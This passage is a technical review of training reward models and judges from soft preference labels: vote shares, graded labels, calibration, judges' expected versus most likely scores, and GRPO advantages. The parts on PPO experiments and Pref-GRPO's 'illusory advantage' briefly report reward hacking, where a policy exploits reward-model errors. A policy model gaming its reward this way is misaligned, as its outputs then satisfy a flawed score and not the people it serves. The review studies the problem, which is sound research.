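which is 0.26 for three voters at *p* = 0.7. The observed share can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. All three voters choose A in 34% of cases, so the soft label is 1 and has no finite optimum, just like a majority label. In 22% of cases most of the three prefer B. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 84 voters.

The errors average out over many similar pairs, as they do with single votes, unless the model memorises individual labels. Developers can also move extreme shares closer to 0.5 by adding a small number of imaginary votes to each side. Adding half a vote to each side turns three votes out of three into 3.5 out of 4, a share of 0.875, for which the optimal gap is 1.95.

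### Indifference or two camps

Even a precise vote share does not measure how strongly annotators prefer one poem to the other. The share is 0.5 if everyone finds poems A and B equally good and picks at random, but also if half the annotators love A and hate B while the other half feel the opposite. The difference matters when a policy gives everyone the same kind of poem, because one group may hate the other's favourite. A poem that nobody hates might then be a better choice than A or B.

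Some reward models try to represent this by predicting an average score *r* and a spread *s* for each output. In the Gaussian version, the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the averages are equal, the probability is 0.5 whatever the spreads are. For any other share, multiplying all averages and spreads by ten leaves the probability unchanged, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out. Comparisons alone can't determine the spread.

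Their remedy is to add coarse ratings of single outputs, in which people judge whether an output clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If 98% of people put a poem above the low bar and 2% put it above the high one, the average is 0 and the spread is about 0.5, so nearly everyone finds it mediocre. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the spread is about 2, so opinions differ widely. These two percentages are enough to calculate the average and the spread if opinions follow a normal distribution, but they would not follow one if people were split into two opposed camps.

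In their experiments, Fang and colleagues took these ratings from an existing reward model or from judge models, because the preference datasets had no human ratings. The learned spread may therefore reflect how hard it is to predict a model's score as well as how much people differ. The method's higher accuracy may also come partly from the extra information in those scores.

### Graded labels

A single annotator can also supply a soft label by saying that A is "slightly better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes turning such answers into numbers, for example 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "same", and using them directly in the soft-label loss. By contrast, the Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference, treated the top two as the same and discarded the rest.

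The method assumes that the average label over annotators equals the share of the population that prefers A. If this holds, graded and two-way labels have the same expected loss, but graded labels are less noisy. For example, if the true share is 0.8, a two-way label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so its variance is 0.16. If annotators can also answer "same", the label might instead be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, which gives the same average but a variance of 0.06.

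Liu and colleagues tested this with labels simulated from a strong reward model's probabilities. They trained two small models five times on each type of label and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Label for each pair | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| One sampled vote | 76.7% | 82.4% |

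Going from two levels to three gave most of the improvement. But on new pairs from the training dataset, accuracy differed by less than one point. The comparison was between graded labels and single noisy votes, so it doesn't show that graded labels would beat a majority of several votes.

In a second experiment, they replaced a quarter of the two-way labels with ties labelled 0.5. The Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, from 76.6% to 76.7%, but its log loss against the simulated probabilities fell from 1.04 to 0.33. The model trained without ties was badly overconfident, which could not be seen from its accuracy.

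The simulation guarantees the assumption about averages, but real annotators may violate it because how strongly people prefer a response differs from how many people prefer it. If all ten annotators find poem A slightly better, the average label is 0.75, but the vote share is 1 because they would all choose A. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. That would align the labels with vote shares, but annotators would have to estimate other people's tastes instead of reporting their own.

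A more cautious option is to use only the order of the grades. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts comparisons by a sign of how strong the preference was, such as agreement between annotators or how quickly someone answered. It sorts within groups, for example separately for each annotator, since a slow reader's quick answer may take longer than a fast reader's slow one. Training then makes the reward gaps follow that order while keeping the preferred output's reward higher. If an annotator took 1.2 seconds over one pair and 2.3 over another, the first pair should get the wider gap, but nobody has to decide how much wider. With simulated answers and response times, the method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training while using 61–83% as much data.

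### Geometric averaging

Direct preference optimisation can use the same soft-label loss, with the gap implied by the policy's probabilities in place of a reward model's gap. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that this makes a policy good at predicting preferences but poor at writing, and proposes a different loss. Where ordinary DPO uses the policy's probability of the preferred output, the new loss uses a weighted geometric average of both probabilities, π(A)^p π(B)^{1−p}. For the rejected output it swaps the weights. After taking logarithms, everything reduces to a factor in front of the gap:

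$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,\Delta r\big).$$

With *p* = 1 this is ordinary DPO. With *p* = 0.5 the factor is zero, so the pair has no effect. The table shows how strongly each loss widens the gap for a 70:30 pair. Negative numbers mean the loss narrows it.

| Current gap | Ordinary DPO, label A | Soft-label loss | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
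| 2 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.28 | 0.07 |

The two treatments of the share begin identically. The soft-label loss then stops widening the reward gap when the predicted probability reaches 0.85, and it narrows any wider gap. Geometric averaging keeps widening the gap for any share above 0.5. Because it uses the share to weight pairs and not as a probability to match, it is not a proper scoring rule, and the resulting gaps don't give calibrated probabilities.

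The researchers tested the losses on summaries, conversations and everyday plans. Since they had no vote shares, they used the probability that the language model PaLM 2-L assigned to each response being better, averaged over both orders of the two responses. They also added closely matched pairs, because the model was typically more than 95% confident on the original datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which PaLM 2-L preferred the trained policy's response to GPT-4's.

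| Task | Before preference training | Ordinary DPO | Soft-label loss | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Helpful conversation | 5.7 | 16.2 | 16.1 | 19.8 |
| Harmless conversation | 31.5 | 41.0 | 39.5 | 43.3 |
| Everyday plans | 24.5 | 66.2 | 35.7 | 72.4 |

On plans, where moderate labels were common, the soft-label loss did far worse than ordinary DPO, even though it had the best average accuracy at predicting which of two plans PaLM 2-L would prefer. The paper's explanation is that matching the vote shares keeps the policy close to the training data, whose most common outputs may be mediocre, and the experiments always picked the policy's most likely next word.

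That explanation is reasonable, but it is more about how far the policy moves than whether the soft labels are right. A correct gap of 0.85 can change the policy a little or a lot, depending on β, so a lower β might have fixed part of the problem. The same model also supplied the labels and judged the results, and its confidence is not a share of human votes. The experiment is good evidence that the best predictor of preferences need not be the best policy, but weaker evidence about what to do when human votes are divided.

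### Evidence from classification

Some image and text classification datasets have 50 to 100 annotators per item, so researchers can compare a small sample of votes with a nearly exact vote share. The results may not fully apply to reward models, because a classifier assigns probabilities to categories for one item, while a reward model has to score two outputs consistently with many others.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images with about 51 human labels each. With the full label distributions, training on vote shares gave a log loss of 0.510 and training on a newly sampled vote in each pass gave 0.505, a difference well within chance variation. Training on majority labels gave 0.728. Accuracy ranged only from 85.7% for majority labels to 87.0% for sampled votes. These results match the mathematical prediction and confirm that majority voting causes the loss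 of information.

With only five votes per image, sampled votes did slightly better than shares (0.560 against 0.586), possibly because a fixed share from few votes is easier to memorise. The evidence is thin, since each condition had five runs, no single comparison was significant after correction for multiple tests, and the loss from training on shares was higher with 50 votes than with 25.

The number of annotators needed depends on the aim. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 3,113 items with 100 annotators each. The models improved when trained on 100-person vote shares instead of majority labels, and the table shows how much of that improvement the models gained with each number of annotators. One measure is the distance between predicted and human distributions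 (KL divergence), and the other is how well the model's uncertainty tracks which items people disagree about.

| Annotators per item | Distance to human distribution | Recognising contested items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Three annotators per item are enough to correct much of the overconfidence, because their votes give a fair idea of how large majorities usually are, but identifying the contested items takes more annotators. This may partly explain why training on every vote did not make contested pairs stand out in *Diverging Preferences*, where most pairs had only three to five votes. Kohli kept the number of items fixed, so a developer with a fixed budget can't tell from the table whether to buy more votes per pair or more pairs.

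### Label smoothing and recalibration as controls

Like training on vote shares, label smoothing makes reward models less confident, but it doesn't require extra votes. It replaces every hard label with a slightly softer one. For preference pairs, using a label of 0.95 instead of 1 lowers the optimal gap between the two responses' rewards from infinity to 2.94. But label smoothing softens every label by the same amount, so it can't distinguish a 60:40 split from a unanimous vote.

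Kohli tried five strengths of smoothing. The best reduced the distance to the human distributions from 0.226 to 0.175. Real shares reduced it to 0.136, so smoothing achieved over half of their improvement. But smoothing did not make the model's uncertainty match human disagreement more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with majority labels, 0.45 to 0.49 with smoothing and 0.64 with real shares. Of the components of the Brier score, smoothing improved calibration and left resolution almost unchanged.

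Recalibration is another cheap alternative, applied after training. Temperature scaling divides every gap by one number *T*, chosen on held-out labels, so the predicted probability becomes σ(Δr/T). Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, measured how much this achieves for rating the severity of cyberbullying, where all five annotators agreed on only 4.1% of comments. They started with a model trained on majority labels:

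| Method | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, no adjustment | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| 12-number adjustment fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| 12-number adjustment fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Training on vote shares, then the same adjustment | 0.137 | 70% |

No model can improve past 0.069, because even a perfect one can't predict which five annotators a comment will get. Training on vote shares added little once the model had been recalibrated. On two other datasets, temperature scaling closed 63% and 27% of the gap, and the larger adjustment fitted to vote shares didn't improve on that.

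Majority labels are a poor basis for recalibration, however. On CIFAR-10H, Tao and colleagues found a temperature of 2.03 with majority labels, which gave a calibration error of 4.29%. Full vote distributions gave a temperature of 3.18 and an error of 1.51%, and one randomly chosen vote per image gave an error of 1.53%. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, likewise found that fitting temperatures to hard labels gave worse Brier scores than fitting them to vote shares in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The average difference was 0.003 for images and 0.079 for text. A few thousand held-out pairs with one vote each should therefore be enough to choose *T* for a reward model, provided nobody has replaced the votes with majority labels.

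A well-chosen temperature makes a reward model's probabilities more trustworthy but does little to help train a policy. Dividing all reward gaps by *T* has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by *T*, and developers tune β anyway. The scale doesn't affect best-of-N selection, and GRPO divides it out. Vote shares can help a policy in a way recalibration can't only if they change the relative sizes of the gaps, making them narrower for contested pairs. Kohli found three annotators least sufficient for this benefit.

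### Tests on preference data

Fang and colleagues compared vote shares with majority labels directly. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models on datasets with several votes per pair and tested them on RewardBench and on the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Training data | Label | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier score | PPE accuracy | PPE Brier score |
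|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Vote share | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Vote share | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Training on vote shares beat training on majority labels in three of the four accuracy comparisons and three of the four Brier score comparisons. Both exceptions were on RewardBench with MultiPref, where majority labels did clearly better. Most RewardBench pairs have a clear winner, so confident predictions are penalized less there. On PPE's real votes, shares gave better Brier scores with both datasets. But predicting 0.5 for every pair would give a Brier score of 0.25, and only one of the four models beat that. Training on shares made the models less overconfident, but they still needed recalibration.

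The team then used reward models trained on MultiPref to select outputs from a 1-billion-parameter policy or to train it, with a larger reward model standing in for human judgement. Vote shares and majority labels gave similar results in best-of-N selection. In PPO, reward hacking soon lowered the true reward with the majority-label model, while the model trained on shares held up better. The ordinary Gaussian model did as badly as the majority-label one, although it was apparently also trained on shares. Soft labels therefore don't reliably prevent reward hacking, and one policy and 500 test prompts are limited evidence for any general claim.

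For video, *Aligning Human Sense* (2026) found that the quality of the distribution matters too. Some complex samples had widely scattered ratings even with several annotators per video. The researchers trained a model to correct these ratings, then trained a reward model on the corrected distributions. They compared it with a reward model trained on the raw ratings by using each to train the video generator Wan2.1 with two different optimisers, and the corrected ratings gave better average results. This supports cleaning up noisy ratings, but corrections can also erase real differences in taste, and we can't tell from the generator's better scores whether the correction removed noise or those differences.

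## Reading a judge's average score or its most likely score

A judge model gives each possible score a probability. Developers can use the most likely score or the average of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. The average score usually agrees with human preferences more often, mainly because it separates outputs that would otherwise tie. This advantage shrinks when the judge writes out its reasoning before scoring.

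### From token probabilities to a score

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a number) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt asks for a whole number from 1 to 9, the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "9" at the position of the score make up the score distribution. Some probability usually goes to other tokens, such as the first word of a comment, so developers divide by the total for the nine scores. If *q*(k) is the model's probability for the token *k*, then

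$$p(k) = \frac{q(k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{9} q(j)}, \qquad \text{expected score} = \sum_{k=1}^{9} k\,p(k).$$

Without the division, an expected score of 8 would come out as 7.2 if a tenth of the probability went to other tokens.

Suppose a judge scores the two goldfish poems separately:

| | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 7 | 7.5 |
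| Poem B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 7 | 6.9 |

Greedy decoding returns 7 for both poems, which is a model tie, while the expected scores put poem A ahead by 0.6. The two measures can also pick different winners. A poem with a 40% chance of an 8, a 35% chance of a 5 and a 25% chance of a 4 has a most likely score of 8 but an expected score of 5.95. It would beat a poem that is certain to get a 7 if we compared their most likely scores, but lose if we compared their expected scores.

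Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, give a mathematical reason to prefer the average. If *Y* is the score a person would give and *a* is the number reported, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-a)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (\mathbb{E}[Y]-a)^2,$$

which is lowest when *a* is the average of *Y*. For poem A, reporting 7.5 gives an error of 0.55 and reporting 7 gives 0.80. The most likely score is the better choice only if nothing but an exact match counts, since 7 would be right half the time and 7.5 never. The argument assumes that the judge's probabilities match the frequencies of human scores. They often don't, so the choice between the two summaries has to rest on tests.

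The same method works for yes-or-no verdicts. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the total probability of all tokens that mean "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no" together. If the judge returned only its more likely verdict, an answer with a 95% chance of a "yes" and one with a 60% chance would both pass, but the probabilities rank the first higher. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the probabilities of verdict tokens in the same way to calculate how likely a judge is to prefer one output to another.

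### Accuracy of the two summaries

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) makes the most thorough comparison. It tested four judges from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which was trained specifically for judging. The test set had 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 pairs on which all human annotators had agreed from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. A judge got half credit when it called a pair a tie.

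Each judge did three tasks: scoring one response at a time, scoring two in the same prompt, and naming the better of two. It did each task with and without first writing a short explanation. Four judges, three tasks, two kinds of prompt and five test sets (MT-Bench and four parts of RewardBench) made 120 cases. The expected score or its equivalent was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of them.

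In the 80 cases where the judge saw both responses, the researchers changed both how they read the score and how they combined the two presentation orders, so the 40 cases with one response at a time give the cleanest evidence. In the published figures, the expected score did better in 33 of these 40, including 19 of the 20 without written reasoning. The table gives the percent accuracy on RewardBench for this task.

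| Judge | Most likely score, with reasoning | Expected score, with reasoning | Most likely score, no reasoning | Expected score, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Without reasoning, the gain is 4 points for GPT-4o and 7 to 9 points for the smaller judges. On MT-Bench, it is 2.7 points for GPT-4o and 9.6 for Llama.

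### Ties explain the gap

When the judges gave no written reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs and Llama's on 35%. On those tied pairs, the expected score picked the right response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. On the other pairs, the most likely score and the expected score were about equally accurate.

These figures account for nearly all of the gain. A tie earns half a point, so using the expected score should raise GPT-4o's accuracy by 17% of 22 points, or 3.7 points, and Llama's by 35% of 19 points, or 6.7 points. The actual gains were 4.0 and 7.1 points. Breaking ties at random would not have produced this gain, so the small differences in expected score carry information about which response people prefer.

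These accuracy tests contained no human ties, so a judge's tie could never be correct. Wang, Zhang and Choi also converted each judge's scores into a predicted strength of preference and compared it with the average human vote on all 1,814 MT-Bench pairs, including ties and split votes. Using expected scores instead of most likely scores reduced the squared error from 0.145 to 0.097 for GPT-4o and from 0.142 to 0.104 for Llama, so the advantage of expected scores doesn't come only from leaving out human ties.

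A finer scale does little to prevent ties in the most likely score. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o still tied on 20% of pairs and Llama on 24%, because judges tend to give round numbers. In one MT-Bench test, GPT-4o gave an average probability of 0.036 to each multiple of five and 0.002 to each of its neighbours. Developers who need whole numbers can instead round the expected score on the fine scale. This reduced ties to 3% for GPT-4o and 7% for Llama, with accuracy within a point of that of the unrounded score.

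Other summaries of the judge's score distribution also work well. One is the chance that a randomly drawn score for one response beats a randomly drawn score for the other. For the goldfish poems, A would win 54% of such draws and B 13%, with 33% tied. Another is the average score minus a penalty if the judge gives a substantial probability to a much lower score. This risk-averse version did slightly better than the plain average on RewardBench, with 88.4% for GPT-4o and 79.9% for Llama. All the methods that used the whole distribution in this way came within about a point of each other, so using the distribution matters much more than how it is summarised.

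### Averaging over both orders

When developers run a comparison in both orders to offset position bias, they can either take a verdict from each run and combine the verdicts, or average the probabilities and then take one verdict. Suppose a judge that tends to favour the first poem gives these probabilities:

| Order | A better | Tie | B better | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A first | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | A |
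| Poem B first | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 | B |
| Average of both | 0.625 | 0.035 | 0.34 | A |

The two verdicts cancel out to a tie, but the average puts A ahead because the judge gave A a much larger lead when A came first than it gave B when B came first.

In one of Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, Llama wrote out its reasoning before choosing A, B or a tie. Averaging before deciding raised its RewardBench accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%. GPT-4o gave contradictory judgments much less often, and its accuracy in the same test rose only from 88.1% to 88.4%.

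Averaging first and then converting the result to a single verdict produces a winner even when the judge's answers conflict. This raised Llama's squared error from 0.240 to 0.265. Keeping the averaged preference as a number reduced the error to 0.222 with almost the same accuracy.

Giving the judge more answer options did not help either. Using averaged probabilities, Llama's accuracy was 74.2% with two options, 73.2% when it could also call a tie, and 70.0% with five grades of preference.

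### Written reasoning narrows the distribution

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that for the two scoring tasks, a judge's expected scores were more accurate in 30 of 40 cases when it did not write out its reasoning before scoring.

Their explanation is that the judge commits itself while writing. Let *z* be the text of an explanation. The judge's full uncertainty about the score *s* is an average over all the explanations it might have written:

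$$P(s) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(s \mid z).$$

The token probabilities after one explanation give only P(s | z). Suppose a judge is equally likely to write a favourable explanation of poem A, which almost always leads to an 8, or a critical one, which almost always leads to a 5. Its average score over many runs would be about 6.5. In any single run, though, the token probabilities are concentrated on 8 or on 5, so the expected score computed from them is nearly the same as the most likely score.

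The measured distributions fit this account. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution on RewardBench was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Llama's fell from 0.101 to 0.060, and the expected score's lead over the most likely score fell from 7.1 points to 3.1.

Reasoning isn't always harmful, since small judges often needed it to name the better of two responses. Prometheus scored 75.4% on MT-Bench with reasoning and 33.4% without it, which is far worse than guessing. The study used one prompt per task and short explanations, and it did not test averaging over several explanations.

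Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appear to have even narrower distributions. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Qwen 3 Omni Thinking rate videos from 1 to 5. Nearly all the probability went to a single score when thinking was on, but it was more spread out when thinking was off or at a minimum. These were ratings of emotion, not quality, but if a judge's probabilities were as concentrated, its average score would be almost the same as its most likely score. The gains measured on 2024 judges are therefore a poor guide to how much using the average score would help with a single run of a current reasoning model.

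More reasoning doesn't necessarily make repeated answers more alike. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) collected repeated ratings of how likely various statements were, and found that raising the reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to the models' distributions. This is compatible with the collapse in token probabilities, because repeated runs also capture how the reasoning varies from run to run.

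### When the probabilities are hidden

Some commercial interfaces return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, or none at all. OpenAI's returned five tokens per position in the experiments for *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), and 20 in Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests. Twenty tokens are usually enough for a scale from 1 to 9. But on the scale from 1 to 99, the returned scores covered only 88% of GPT-4o's probability on RewardBench when it gave no reasoning.

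Without access to the judge's score probabilities, developers have to run it several times and average the scores. For the goldfish poems, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 1.07/√n with *n* runs per poem. With ten runs each, that is 0.34, compared with a true difference of 0.6. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 114 runs per poem, whereas one run per poem with visible probabilities gives the exact averages. If the judge reasons before scoring, repeated runs have the advantage of also averaging over its explanations.

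*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) points out that some outputs get nearly the same score on every run, while the scores of others vary widely. A fixed total number of runs therefore gives more precise averages if the outputs with more variable scores get more runs than the rest, instead of every output getting the same number.

### Conflicts between scores and comparisons

A judge may give two responses the same score but prefer one in a direct comparison. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that such conflicts arise because whole-number scores discard information. It proves that two score distributions can have the same most likely score but different expected scores, as happens with the goldfish poems. In its method, the judge scores responses on a 100-point scale, and the expected score is then converted back to a five-point scale.

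A pair counted as a conflict if the scores and the comparison gave different results, including when only one of them was a tie. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, using expected scores reduced conflicts from 23.32% of pairs to 14.89%. A simpler version, which multiplied scores by their probabilities without dividing by the total, reduced them to 15.77%, so most of the benefit came from using the probabilities.

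The second problem they studied was inconsistency among the comparisons themselves. A judge might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or call A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C. Their baseline ran each comparison in both orders and recorded contradictory verdicts as ties, which created many inconsistencies of the second kind. Adding the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict reduced the share of five-response sets with an inconsistency from 15.22% to 4.40%. The verdicts also matched the human-checked labels slightly more often (81.61% against 80.42%), and with the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, agreement improved by nearly 7 points.

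TrustJudge clearly makes a judge's scores and comparisons more consistent with each other, but the evidence that it brings the scores closer to human ones is weak. On the five-point scale, its expected scores were closer than the ordinary scores to the human-checked score in 51.8% of cases for Llama-3.1-70B and 45.4% for Llama-3.2-3B, about what coin flips would give.

The researchers also tested a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Using expected scores reduced its conflict rate from 58.75% to 49.28%, still about twice that of the ordinary Llama model of the same size. They suspect that training on mathematics had damaged its ability to judge. Results from one weak model aren't enough to determine how well the method works for reasoning judges in general.

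### No score range is best everywhere

The choice of scale also affects the results. JudgeMoE compared ranges of 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100 on tasks such as summarising, dialogue and translation. Its six small judges included newer models, such as Qwen3.5-9B from 2026. It measured how closely each judge's ranking of outputs matched the ranking from human scores. Each of the five ranges came first at least once across 30 combinations of dataset and judge. Expected scores beat most likely scores in most runs, so this advantage is not limited to judges from 2024.

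A developer could pick the range for each task using a separate set of human-scored examples. In a test on 24 combinations, this gave an average rank correlation of 0.187, compared with 0.181 for always using 1–10 and 0.149 for always using 1–5. Choosing the best range with hindsight would have given 0.257. The best range varies, but this method missed most of the possible gain because the range that did best on the examples did not reliably do best on new data.

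### What an average leaves out

A judge that is certain a poem is mediocre, and deserves a 3, gives it an expected score of 3. The expected score is also 3 if the judge gives equal probabilities to 1 and 5, even though the poem may then be excellent or terrible. A developer who wants to avoid terrible outputs, or to send doubtful cases to a person, therefore needs the spread of the judge's probabilities as well as the average.

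An average also treats the steps of the scale as equal. Suppose a third poem has a 45% chance of a 1 and a 55% chance of a 5. Its expected score is 3.2, so it beats the poem that is certain to get a 3. But if the step from 4 to 5 means so little to people that a 5 is worth only 4, its expected score drops to 2.65 and it loses. Comparing the most likely scores avoids this problem because the result depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the steps between them.

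Averaging can't remove a bias that affects the whole distribution. If a judge adds a point to every long answer, the expected score is a point too high as well. Using several judges helps only with errors that they don't share. If *m* judges have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

JudgeMoE measured an average correlation of 0.78 between the errors of its six judges. With that correlation, averaging six judges removes less than a fifth of the error variance, and averaging more judges could never remove more than 22%.

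### The judge's uncertainty and people's disagreement

A judge can be uncertain about a poem, giving equal probabilities to scores of 1 and 5, even when people all agree about it. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the spread of the judge's distribution with the spread of human votes on 961 MT-Bench pairs and found rank correlations from −0.04 to 0.27. For single responses from HelpSteer2, GPT-4o's spread had a correlation of 0.36 with human disagreement about correctness and almost none with disagreement about verbosity. The probabilities therefore give some information about which outputs people disagree on, but far too little to replace a set of human votes.

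Chen and colleagues trained judges directly to match human distributions, using datasets with several human labels per item. Training penalised the distance (KL divergence) between the judge's probabilities and the shares of annotators who chose each label. Since a few annotators give only a rough estimate of those shares, training also shifted the shares slightly in the direction that the judge currently handled worst. The table covers three of the four datasets: SNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), SummEval (rating summaries from 1 to 5) and MT-Bench. Accuracy is the percentage of items on which the judge's most likely label matches the most common human one.

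| Judge | SNLI distance | SNLI accuracy | SummEval distance | SummEval accuracy | MT-Bench distance | MT-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained | 1.75 | 85.5 | 2.82 | 35.2 | 2.48 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 2.08 | 83.1 | 4.94 | 22.7 | 3.36 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the most common label | 0.72 | 92.6 | 0.74 | 45.8 | 0.83 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on human distributions | 0.31 | 93.0 | 0.52 | 46.6 | 0.68 | 63.6 |

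The untrained judges' distributions were far from the human ones. Much of that distance probably comes from overconfidence, because KL divergence heavily penalises probabilities close to zero. If a fifth of annotators choose a label that the judge gives a one-in-a-million chance, that label alone adds 2.4 to the distance. Training on the most common label removed most of the distance. Training on the distributions reduced it further, by more than half on SNLI but by less than a fifth on MT-Bench, where some pairs had only one human vote. Accuracy changed by less than a point.

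The experiment had no recalibrated judge as a control, so some of the further reduction might have been possible without training on distributions. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy with the most likely label, so it is also unclear whether a judge with more human-like distributions would rank outputs better by expected score.

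## Using expected scores as training rewards

A judge's expected score usually agrees with people more often than its most likely score does. Expected scores also give the policy more to learn from, because they separate outputs that would tie on whole-number scores. The evidence that training on them produces better policies is much weaker, and coarser rewards did better in two of the closest comparisons.

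### How GRPO turns scores into updates

In GRPO, an answer's advantage over the others in its group is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where r_i is the answer's reward, and r̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table shows the advantages for three sets of rewards, with and without the division by s.

| Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages | Advantages without division |
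|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1 | 0.07 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 |
| 1, 4, 4, 7 | 2.12 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | −3, 0, 0, 3 |

In the first row, the judge's most likely score is 4 for every answer, so the policy learns nothing from this prompt. The second row shows what the expected scores of the same four answers could be. With these scores, training encourages one answer and discourages another exactly as strongly as in the third row, where the answers range from terrible to good.

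Unless all the rewards in a group are equal, dividing by their standard deviation gives them a standard deviation of 1. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes this as weighting each group by the inverse of its spread. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers per group, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between the rewards. Scores of 4.01 and 4.00 give advantages of 1 and −1, and so do scores of 9 and 1.

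Coarse rewards often leave groups with no training signal. In *PAPO* (2026), the language model Qwen2.5-7B received a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% over training, and accuracy levelled off at the same time. The missing signal may have caused the plateau, but a model that has learned all it can would also produce more groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong. A judge with nine possible scores would give every answer in a group the same score less often than this two-valued reward does.

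Some of the signal that expected scores restore is real. In the tests on 2024 judges, when two responses had the same most likely score, the expected score picked the one people preferred about 70% of the time. Those were benchmark pairs with a clear human preference, though. Four answers from the same policy late in training are probably more alike, which would make the expected score right less often.

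### When the answers are equally good

If the four answers in the second row are really equally good, the gap between 3.9 and 4.1 is an error. GRPO turns it into a full-sized update, as in the earlier example of a group of good videos. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" and links it to reward hacking. Image reward models are prone to producing illusory advantages because they tend to give similar scores to similar images generated from the same prompt.

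The harm depends on whether the judge's errors are random or systematic. If they are random, an answer that gains 0.1 in one group may lose 0.1 in the next, so the updates partly cancel and the main effect is less efficient training. But if the judge always gives an extra 0.1 to poems containing "shimmering", those poems get the highest advantages in every group of otherwise equal poems, even though the bonus is tiny.

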